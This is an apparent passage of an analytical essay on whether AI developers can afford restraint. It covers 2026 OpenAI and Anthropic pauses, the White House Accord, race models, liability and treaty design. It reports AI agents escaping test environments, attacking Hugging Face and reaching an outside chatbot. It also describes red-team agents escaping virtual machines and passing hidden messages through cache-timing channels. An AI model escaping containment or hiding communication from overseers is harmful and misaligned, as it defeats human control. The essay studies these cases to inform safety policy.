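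But both companies acted with more restraint later in 2026 than these clauses suggest. In June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. By November it was delaying a model without waiting for rivals to do the same. In August, a rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which also contains the clause about rivals, held up the company's next major model.

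### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In mid-July 2026, an agent based on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In early August, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model, Astra, might cross the critical threshold for hacking ability in the company's framework. OpenAI's rules then required stronger safeguards before development could resume, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

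OpenAI announced its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Some of that work had restarted, but the largest run it had ever planned was still on hold.

The company acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the new monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. If that work took up 30% of the company's computing power, monitoring would need another 6%. Unlike the pause, this extra computing use continues for as long as the monitoring does.

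OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time. Investors were disappointed that its revenue had grown only 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI's quarterly operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. On a simple version of the argument from competition, a company in this position would not slow down.

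The pause did not affect the products closest to sale, though. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the Astra line reached customers within about three months of the announcement.

The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that Altman also said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". The title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that Meta did not follow.

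The second pause began on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a wrong setting in a supposedly offline environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and restarted on 1 October.

Both pauses followed incidents, which makes them weaker evidence of voluntary sacrifice. A company whose model has just broken into another firm's systems has to think about lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers, and stopping for two weeks may be the profitable choice. Some observers quoted by 刘 suspected that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for training runs that were going badly. People outside the company would struggle to tell such an excuse from a real safety pause.

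### Training without the live internet

When OpenAI resumed training, it kept frontier models off the live internet. Of the acts in the table, this is the closest to a containment restriction, because it lets a model act freely inside a closed environment. Agents in training still use browsers, code and other tools, but they work in what OpenAI calls an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

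People who knew the work had expected training without internet access to be burdensome. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an unnamed OpenAI security engineer who wrote in September that training needs many outside resources and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that disconnecting the data centres would in effect require moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

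OpenAI seems to have avoided the worst of this by isolating the models instead of the buildings. It now says that training and most evaluation don't require live access. OpenAI has an interest in making that claim, and a model trained on stored pages may be worse at using live ones. Still, the case suggests that forecasts can overstate how much a restriction will hurt a developer when they assume that everyone will keep working as before.

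Keeping the models contained takes continuing effort. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI left some connections open to services such as logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack its own training environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of those services. Other agents escaped the virtual machines that isolated them, or passed messages to each other by manipulating a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load. A rival that doesn't contain its models avoids the work of finding and closing such holes.

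Anthropic began limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Like OpenAI, it had disclosed in July that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, so both companies may have been responding to similar accidents. Whatever the reason, when both accept the limit, neither falls far behind the other, even without an agreement.

The rule has lasted longer than the pauses. On 18 November, OpenAI still listed sandboxed environments as its safeguard during research, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI plans to keep the rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it didn't describe those safeguards.

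The training rule gives customers no reason to leave, because OpenAI still sells agents that browse the web and withholds live browsing only from the copies in training. If OpenAI removed live browsing from its products while rivals kept theirs, it would lose sales, and we can't infer from the training rule how it would respond to that loss.

### Anthropic's delays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June. He thought it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic gave up more here than any developer did in the table's other cases. The delay didn't visibly drive customers away, since Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, though it might have grown faster with Mythos on general sale. Evidently, a firm whose other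 products are selling well can hold back its best one for a few months and still grow.

On 30 November, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no incident prompted the decision and that the delay would continue if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory.

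UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes other drawbacks. Dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were moving. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said it would make up for part of the delay but by no means all.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so most of the progress that matters does too.

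The 14-day wait sounds smaller than the pretraining delay but could have a larger effect, because it would apply to each new frontier model, while the pretraining delay happens only once. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lifland expects that if the company kept this up throughout the time AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. However, safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

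METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would have produced as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

#### Whether anyone can check the delay

*Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. One reader of StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have been working on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose the pause if it were a cover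 for racing.

The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, is better evidence. In it, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and listed the risk that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so Tech Trenches, otherwise scornful, accepts that Anthropic did delay something.

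Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but the rise is weak evidence of what investors think of restraint. An index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that same day, which forced some funds to buy, and careful readers of the prospectus already knew of the delay. The rise is also no evidence of how investors would react to a permanent restriction on what Anthropic sells.

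#### Whether rivals followed

Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement of their own. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, which is different from a matching delay.

Amodei thinks good practices also spread through recruiting. In a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he asks new employees who joined because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and that after a few have done so, those companies take more interest in the practice. For example, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, and OpenAI then promised the same. thezvi adds that both have since given the evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

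Competition for scarce researchers should do most to encourage practices that cost a company less than the recruits are worth. A company might well admit a few evaluators to attract researchers, but it would need a far stronger reason to stop selling agents.

A commenter on the LessWrong post explained why Anthropic might delay but not stop. Suppose things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic develops the technology quickly, and 60% of the time if another developer does. By dropping out, Anthropic would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can reason this way, and several probably do.

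### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The Accord is the nearest thing so far to a common rule among the leading US developers. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces the wording of its four commitments:

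1. Each company will run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models during training and deployment, covering areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The controls should also ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same thing.
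4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the process and receive the reports.

Gan describes the Accord as having audits but no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. The text supports this, since none of its four commitments mentions pace or attaches a consequence to a breach. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* confirms that the one-page document is not legally binding and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. The Accord also doesn't specify what the auditors must test. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

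The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* reports a suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking its promises, because they are public. The threat of punishment might deter a company from skipping its audit, but the commission couldn't enforce a limit that the Accord doesn't contain.

The Accord also leaves out large companies. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Accord's four commitments are weaker than some signatories had said they wanted. The day before, OpenAI had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. None of the commitments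 includes this condition.

The Accord changes almost nothing for a developer considering an oracle or low-impact design. A rival can comply fully while selling an agent that acts without human approval, as long as the agent does what the rival intended. The Accord's external audits could become useful, though, if the companies later agreed on a restriction and needed someone to check compliance.

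### Was the restraint affordable only because it was cheap?

On one reading, this record refutes the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI slowed down while it was losing ground to Anthropic, and Anthropic held back a model it believed was months ahead. Neither waited for a treaty or a law. Both companies kept growing, so a leading developer can evidently survive a moderate loss of speed.

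On the other reading, the restraint lasted only where it put developers at little disadvantage. The pauses ended within weeks, and Mythos went on sale after four months. The one limit with no end date applies to training, where stored web pages are mostly sufficient, and does not restrict the product. Anthropic withdrew its open-ended promise to stop if its safety measures fell behind.

The second reading fits oracle and low-impact designs better, because these designs would reduce what customers can buy for as long as developers kept them. The Mythos case is the best evidence against this reading, but a four-month wait for a better model is easier to sell than a product that will never act by itself. The record can't show which reading is right, because developers choose which kinds of restraint to attempt. If they avoid the costly kinds because they expect to lose to competitors, those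 kinds will never appear in a table like the one above, whether or not the expectation is correct. A developer could test that expectation on a small scale by keeping human approval compulsory in one product for a year after its competitors had dropped it, and counting how many customers left.

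## Lowering the cost or binding rivals under national law

If developers keep only the restrictions that cost them little, they will keep an oracle or low-impact design only if someone lowers its cost or imposes the same cost on rivals. The table lists ways to do this without a treaty, starting with those that require the least from others.

| Measure | Who has to cooperate | Premise it weakens |
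|---|---|---|
| Restrict only the most dangerous actions | Nobody else | Restricted systems forgo value |
| Sell where errors are expensive | Some customers | Restricted systems forgo value |
| Use the system mainly for safety research | Funders | The loss is large enough to matter |
| Insurance and public purchasing | Insurers and governments | The loss is large enough to matter |
| Windfall clause | Every serious rival | The loss is large enough to matter |
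| Sanctions and rewards between developers | Other careful developers | Developers respond by loosening the restriction |
| Liability | Courts | Restricted systems forgo value |
| National law | Legislators and regulators | Rivals can capture the value |

### What a developer can do alone

Suppose 20 of the bookkeeping agent's 1,000 nightly entries are payments to new bank accounts. If the clerk has to approve only those, review takes 10 minutes and costs $5, instead of more than eight hours and $250. Stopping one wrong $10,000 payment every 1,000 nights would save an average of $10 a night, twice the cost of the review. The clerk may also read more carefully, since Anthropic's testers caught more dangerous commands when they had seen fewer prompts.

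A partial restriction fails if the developer lists the wrong actions. A restriction on paying new accounts, for example, might not stop an agent from changing the bank details of an existing supplier. The most dangerous actions may also be the ones customers pay most for, as with an agent that looks for security holes in software.

The developer could instead sell a fully restricted system to customers whose errors cost more than the break-even figure. But rivals can offer these customers an agent with optional approvals, and Codex and Claude Code already have stricter settings. The developer keeps an advantage only with customers who want a system that can't act at all, perhaps because they fear that an attacker or a careless employee would switch the approvals off. That group will probably shrink as agents become more reliable.

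A developer that uses its oracle mainly for safety research doesn't need customers for it. It can fund the work with revenue from other products or with donations, such as the computing resources that NVIDIA gave LawZero. The restriction then has to last only until the research is done, as in Byrnes's plan to ask an oracle how to design a safe agent. This approach fails if a rival builds a dangerous agent before the research is done, or if the rival ignores the results. The developer will also be tempted to use unrestricted agents for the research, since they may do it faster.

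### Insurers and public buyers

An insurer can make restricting an AI financially worthwhile by charging a lower premium for the restricted version. Suppose an unrestricted agent has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, and a restricted version has a 0.1% chance. An insurer that adds 30% to the expected loss would charge $65,000 a year for the unrestricted agent and $13,000 for the restricted one. The restricted version is then the better buy for any customer who values the agent's extra freedom to act at less than $52,000 a year.

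To set those prices, the insurer has to know the two probabilities. With 1,000 customers using each version, it would expect five losses a year from the unrestricted version and one from the restricted version, and developers replace their models long before it could collect enough data. An insurer that can't estimate the risk may exclude AI from its policies, which gives customers no reason to prefer the restricted version. Policies also limit payouts, so if one pays at most $10 million and a failure does $1 billion of damage, the premium reflects only 1% of the harm.

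Governments can require human approval in the systems they buy. This gives developers a reason to offer a restricted product and may cover the cost of designing one. But a rival can sell that product to the government and an unrestricted agent to everyone else. Military buyers may want less human control, because it slows them down and requires more staff.

### Pledging to share very large profits

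In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and others proposed the windfall clause, a pledge to donate a large share of any enormous profits from AI. They mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI more fairly, but the pledge can also make a race safer, as the race models showed.

The firm in front might seem to have the least reason to sign, but in the model of Bova and colleagues it often gains by doing so. Let s be the probability that the leader's AI works without the clause, and d how bad the firm considers the donations, as a fraction of how bad a disaster would be. The smallest pledge that allows the leader to be completely safe and still win is

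τ = (1 − s) / (1 − sd)

If s is 0.3 and d is 0.2, the pledge is 74% of the profits. Signing raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.85, on a scale where winning safely and keeping all the profits is worth 1.

The leader refuses if d is greater than 1 / (1 + s). When s is 0.9, that limit is 0.53. A leader with a d of 0.6 would have to pledge 22% of its profits for complete safety, and its payoff would fall from 0.90 to 0.87. A leader that is already completely safe would only lose money.

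Firms can also sign the clause before anyone knows who is ahead. In Bova and colleagues' main example, two firms gain from pledging their entire windfall if d is at most about 0.4. The firm that turns out to be ahead may later want a smaller pledge, but it will usually prefer the original clause to having none.

The clause does little to help a company that is losing ordinary sales. The bookkeeping firm will never earn a windfall, so a promise to share one doesn't affect its decision about the clerk. Bova and colleagues also assume that firms can't earn a windfall without risking disaster. If a developer could earn one from a safe oracle, it would have to give away the same share as a reckless rival.

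### Sanctions and rewards between developers

Careful developers can penalise careless ones by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, and can reward each other by sharing knowledge and staff. Whether these measures help depends on how risky the race is.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race in which a company that skips safety precautions moves s times as fast as a careful one, but has a probability p of losing everything it has gained. Companies tend to copy others that earn more. When the final prize is close and far larger than the income along the way, the model has three zones. The percentages below are for s = 1.5.

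| Risk to a careless company | What companies do | Effect of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − 1/s (33%) | Skip precautions, and earn more than if all were careful | Holds back useful progress |
| Between the two limits | Skip precautions, though they would earn more if all were careful | Can help |
| Above 1 − 1/(3s) (78%) | Take precautions | Unnecessary |

If carelessness carries a 60% risk and the prize is worth 100 for each round a careful company needs to finish, two careful companies get about 50 a round each, and two careless ones get about 30. But a careless company racing a careful one can expect 60, because it finishes sooner and takes the whole prize. So companies drift towards carelessness, even though this leaves them all poorer.

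In this model, even if the speed advantage of skipping precautions falls from 1.5 to 1.1, companies still won't choose precautions by themselves until the risk reaches about 70%, because a slightly faster company still wins everything. Narrowing the performance gap is therefore more likely to help a developer keep a restriction in an ordinary market, where a small gap loses only some of the customers. Careful companies also do better in the model if the prize is far off and income along the way matters more.

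The model includes only the companies' own gains and losses. A government that also counted harm to everyone else would want precautions at risks well below 33%.

A second paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), models careful companies that can give up some of their own speed to slow a careless rival or speed up another careful company.

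Sanctions reduced carelessness in the middle zone even when they slowed the company imposing them as much as its target. Stronger sanctions made more of that zone safe. But when sanctions were very effective and only slightly slowed the company imposing them, they also suppressed risk-taking in the low-risk zone, where the companies as a group would have gained from it.

Rewards help only if they add more speed than they cost the giver. If g is the difference, the risk at which rewarding companies tend to displace careless ones falls from 1 − 1/(3s) to

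1 − (1 + g) / (3s)

With s at 1.5 and g at 1, it falls from 78% to 56%. Rewards did no damage in the low-risk zone. But a careful company does best by accepting rewards and giving none, so few companies keep giving them. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the risk is unknown, and that sanctions may work better once the risk is clearly high.

In this model, copying a rival's last move doesn't make the race any safer, because a company that cuts corners in the first round stays ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, however, the threat to respond can make the race safer if firms see each other's moves quickly enough.

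AI companies have few practical ways to slow one another down. A company that refuses to share research with a careless rival may delay that rival by a few weeks, or hardly at all if the rival has its own researchers and computing power. Governments can impose much stronger sanctions.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability makes unrestricted agents less profitable by making developers pay for the damage their agents do. Suppose that, before any liability, an agent earns its developer $50 more per task than a restricted system would, but once in 10,000 tasks it does $1 million of damage to someone who isn't a customer. The expected damage is $100 per task, so a developer that pays for all of it earns $50 less per task with the agent. If victims recover only 40% of their losses, perhaps because they can't prove what the agent did, the developer still earns $10 more per task with the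 agent.

No developer can pay for the worst harms. A company with $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most 1% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit is a hundredth as strong as it should be. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the limit of the policy.

Liability could also encourage developers to add human approval steps that involve no real review. If courts hold whoever clicked "accept" liable, a developer can shift its liability to that person by adding a prompt that nobody reads. To avoid this, courts would have to ask whether the person had the time and information to refuse.

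### How US law limited automated trading

High-frequency trading is a useful precedent for national law because competition had already removed people from individual trading decisions. Until October 2006, people traded stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange mainly by hand on its floor, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). The exchange then began to offer fully automated access. The commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes programs that could send more than 1,000 orders a second and route them within microseconds. A firm whose staff approved each order would have been too slow to get most of the prices it wanted.

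Some brokers went further and let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name with no automatic checks either. Bypassing the broker's systems could make trading faster and cheaper. A broker that insisted on checks would have offered a slower service, so competition discouraged automatic checks too. The SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it places 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

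The market access rule, which brokers had to follow from July 2011, banned this unchecked access. Every broker with direct access to an exchange must run automatic checks that block orders before they go out if they look like mistakes or exceed preset limits on credit or capital. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applies those limits to each customer's total and to the broker's own. The broker must generally control the checks itself and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

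#### Knight Capital

A year later, the trading firm Knight Capital had the kind of failure the rule was meant to prevent. According to the SEC (2013), Knight had left an unused function in its order-routing software and accidentally broken it in 2005. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly. When the market opened on 1 August, some orders triggered the old function, which couldn't detect when an order was complete. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

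Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails identifying an error in the router. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. People couldn't have approved each order at this scale. At two seconds per order, one person would need about three months without a break to approve 4 million.

An automatic control could have stopped the router quickly, for instance by comparing the orders leaving it with the 212 that had come in. Knight had no adequate control of that kind. It also hadn't connected the account that received the unwanted shares to its automatic controls on the firm's total exposure.

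The SEC charged Knight with breaking the market access rule, and Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. Its trading loss was 38 times as large as the penalty. The case is discouraging evidence about liability, because Knight stood to bear the full cost of its mistakes and still lacked basic controls. The rule didn't prevent the loss either, since Knight hadn't complied with it. Inspections are still needed, as *Market Access Rule*, from the brokerage industry's self-regulator FINRA, lists continuing failures by firms, such as setting unreasonable limits or leaving some types of order out of the checks.

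#### What carries over to AI

The rule applied to every broker, so none could legally win customers by skipping the checks. The SEC expected the controls to cost brokers as a group about $100 million to set up and about $100 million a year to maintain. Knight's loss alone would have paid for the setup and more than three years of maintenance.

The rule didn't bring back human approval, and trading remained far too fast for it. Even IEX, a US exchange that deliberately delays orders, holds them for only 350 microseconds, about 1/86,000 of the clerk's 30 seconds.

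A government could set similar limits for AI agents. It might cap the money an agent can move in an hour or the number of records it can delete, or require the agent to stop when its actions far outnumber the requests it has received. These limits resemble the closed environments and action guards that some developers already use, and most customers would barely notice them. The trading case supports laws of this kind, but it provides no evidence that a government could restrict an entire industry to oracles, which would burden developers and their customers far more.

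AI agents are also harder to limit than trades. Every stock order has a price and passes through a broker, so a regulator knows what to count and whom to inspect. A message that persuades someone to make a bad decision has no price, and a person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer doesn't go through a company that could check how they use it.

### What current AI laws require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, and this requirement isn't yet in force. An amendment in July 2026 postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of products such as medical devices. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026),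 attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and to national authorities that weren't ready.

Even then, the Act won't generally require a person to approve each action. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. An agent that acts without prior approval could comply if someone monitors it and can stop it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities may be exempt.

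The Act also gives developers little reward for choosing a more restricted design. The Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). A tool that recommends which job applicants to reject therefore has the same classification as an agent that rejects them itself.

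An exemption covers systems that don't materially influence a decision. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives sorting documents and looking up regulations as examples. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that human involvement can count when a developer claims this kind of exemption. But an oracle whose advice is good enough to compete with an agent would probably influence decisions too much to qualify.

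The AI Act has no separate category for agents, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* But a model's autonomy and tool use can count toward classifying it as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties to manage that risk. This gives developers a modest reason to limit autonomy. Developers also can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a job among several agents because, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines cover linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

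Regulators may struggle to tell whether oversight is real. The Act requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause this bias. A company could supply every required warning, and its staff could still approve a plainly dangerous command, as most of Anthropic's testers did. A regulator could check for this by planting errors, as the bookkeeping firm would in its own test.

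The main US state laws on advanced AI deal mostly with transparency. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 adds annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a major cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but a developer only has to explain how it manages that risk, so it can comply and still sell an agent that never asks for approval.

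A stricter national law could cover foreign companies that sell in the country, much as the market access rule covers foreign traders who use an American broker. That would protect a restricted developer's sales at home. It wouldn't stop a foreign lab from using unrestricted agents in its own research, or a foreign military from using them in weapons. Limiting those uses would require an agreement between states.

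## Drafting a binding agreement and checking compliance

States that want to hold each other to a restriction must decide what to forbid, who must comply, how to detect a breach and how to respond to one. These decisions affect each other, because a ban that nobody can check gives little protection to states that comply. The 1963 nuclear test ban, for example, left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses that treaty and many others as precedents for a draft agreement on AI. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

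### What to forbid

The strictest restrictions may be the easiest to agree on, as Steve Byrnes argued in the same 2019 post that proposed bootstrapping, which he has since partly disowned. He thought any safe design would leave room for a more powerful and less safe one. For example, a low-impact agent gets less done than the same agent without the penalty. Better engineering therefore can't remove the need for people to agree to stop at some point. Byrnes thought they might as well stop at oracles, which could already speed up technological development and help people think clearly.

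He also thought an oracle rule would be easier to audit than a rule about agents. His version of the rule was that "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen". An auditor can look for a network connection or a robot arm, but to decide whether an agent is "low-impact enough", the auditor would have to examine the measure of impact, the baseline and the penalty weight λ. Even a treaty that set a minimum λ would be easy to evade, because a developer could raise the task rewards to match.

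Byrnes also expected a technical barrier to help. A rogue employee could delete the code that restrains a low-impact agent, whereas turning an oracle into an agent should take some work. He admitted it probably wouldn't take much. This part of the argument is weaker now that much of the difference between a chat assistant and an agent is in the scaffold.

Byrnes assumed that engineers could build oracles that answer honestly, and he claimed only that an oracle rule would be less hard to enforce than the alternatives. He wanted to ban general agents that model the world and leave narrow robots alone, but he wasn't sure where to draw the line between them. His bright-line pixel rule applies only to systems that count as AGI, so it depends on that unclear boundary.

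Kaj Sotala replied to Byrnes that companies would exploit the unclear boundary of narrow AI. A company that has gained from every upgrade to its AI would insist that the next one is still narrow, especially if stopping would help a competitor. Sotala quoted Goertzel and Pitt, who asked how a government that banned AI trading systems would stop a hedge fund programmer from replacing the approved code with better machine-learning code. Byrnes answered that he had only compared two coordination problems, and conceded that the comparison doesn't matter if neither can be solved.

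Sotala also objected that people may approve whatever the system advises. They may lack the time, motivation or confidence to check the advice, and an official who follows it has an excuse if things go wrong. He cited cases where organisations used secret models to fire teachers and give some offenders harsher sentences. Some people had plausible reasons to think a model was wrong but followed it because they couldn't prove it.

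An auditor who applied the pixel rule would have found no violation in these cases, or in Anthropic's study, where many testers approved a plainly dangerous command. An agreement could also require people to review the advice properly, and inspectors could test this by planting errors. But the states would have to agree on how many errors a reviewer must catch, which is the kind of unclear boundary Byrnes wanted to avoid.

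### Customers who turn an oracle into an agent

A customer can turn an oracle into an agent without the developer's help. Say the bookkeeping firm starts selling an oracle to comply with a treaty. One of its customers writes a short program that sends the oracle the state of the ledger and requests the next command to run. The program runs that command, sends back the result and requests another. This works even if the oracle's text appears only on a screen, because the program can read the screen. The firm obeys the rule because the oracle only outputs text, but the program changes the ledger 1,000 times overnight with nobody watching.

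A rule that binds only developers doesn't forbid this, but it could require them to make such scaffolds impractical, for example by limiting each customer to 100 questions a day. A chemist who asks ten wouldn't be affected. The bookkeeping job, at one question per invoice, would take ten days instead of one night, unless the customer opened ten accounts. Developers would therefore have to check customers' identities. They would also have to make exceptions for large firms. A firm whose 500 employees each ask 20 questions a day needs a limit of at least 10,000, which is enough for a scaffold to do the bookkeeping job ten times.

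Question limits don't work once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without those limits. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public.

Extending the ban to customers would close the gap in the agreement's text, but inspectors would have far more people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. There were about 47 million professional software developers worldwide in 2025, and many of them could write a scaffold.

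### Who has to comply

An agreement can apply to models, to their deployment or to the computing power behind them.

| Target | Example of a rule | Who must comply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | No developer may train a general system to act by itself | AI developers | Customers can add a scaffold |
| Deployment | Nobody may connect a general system to a bank account without human approval | Everyone who uses AI | Inspectors can't watch them all |
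| Computing power | Nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of computation | Chip makers, data centres and developers | An oracle and an agent of the same size face the same limit |

One reader of Byrnes's post preferred to regulate chips because nobody can make them in a basement, only a few factories produce them, and large collections of them use a lot of electricity. The reader also saw a danger that unused chips would pile up and make progress very sudden if someone later broke the limit.

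An oracle rule is harder to check than a limit on training, because it concerns what a model does once it is running. Scher and colleagues think it would be much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors can prevent large-scale training by allowing only slow cables. But slow cables can't block an agent while allowing an oracle, since a page of advice takes a few thousand bytes and an order to pay a supplier takes even fewer.

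The agreement also has to cover enough states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Aguirre's proposal

In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (last revised in March 2025), Aguirre (2023) proposes stopping the development of superintelligence while leaving room for powerful tools. He considers systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence the most dangerous, and would treat systems that lack one of these properties more leniently.

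*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes capping the total computation behind any model's output at 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of AI) and the speed at which any model runs at 10^20 FLOP a second. A cluster running at the speed cap would reach the total cap in about 116 days. No developer had used that much computation to train a model when Aguirre wrote the essay.

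The appendices to Keep the Future Human, starting with *Compute accounting technical details*, explain how to count training compute. The total includes the compute used to train any AI that helped produce the training data. If a developer spends 2 × 10^26 FLOP training an oracle on answers from a model that took 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the oracle counts as 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP and breaks the cap. Without this rule, a developer could get around the cap by training a small model to imitate a large one.

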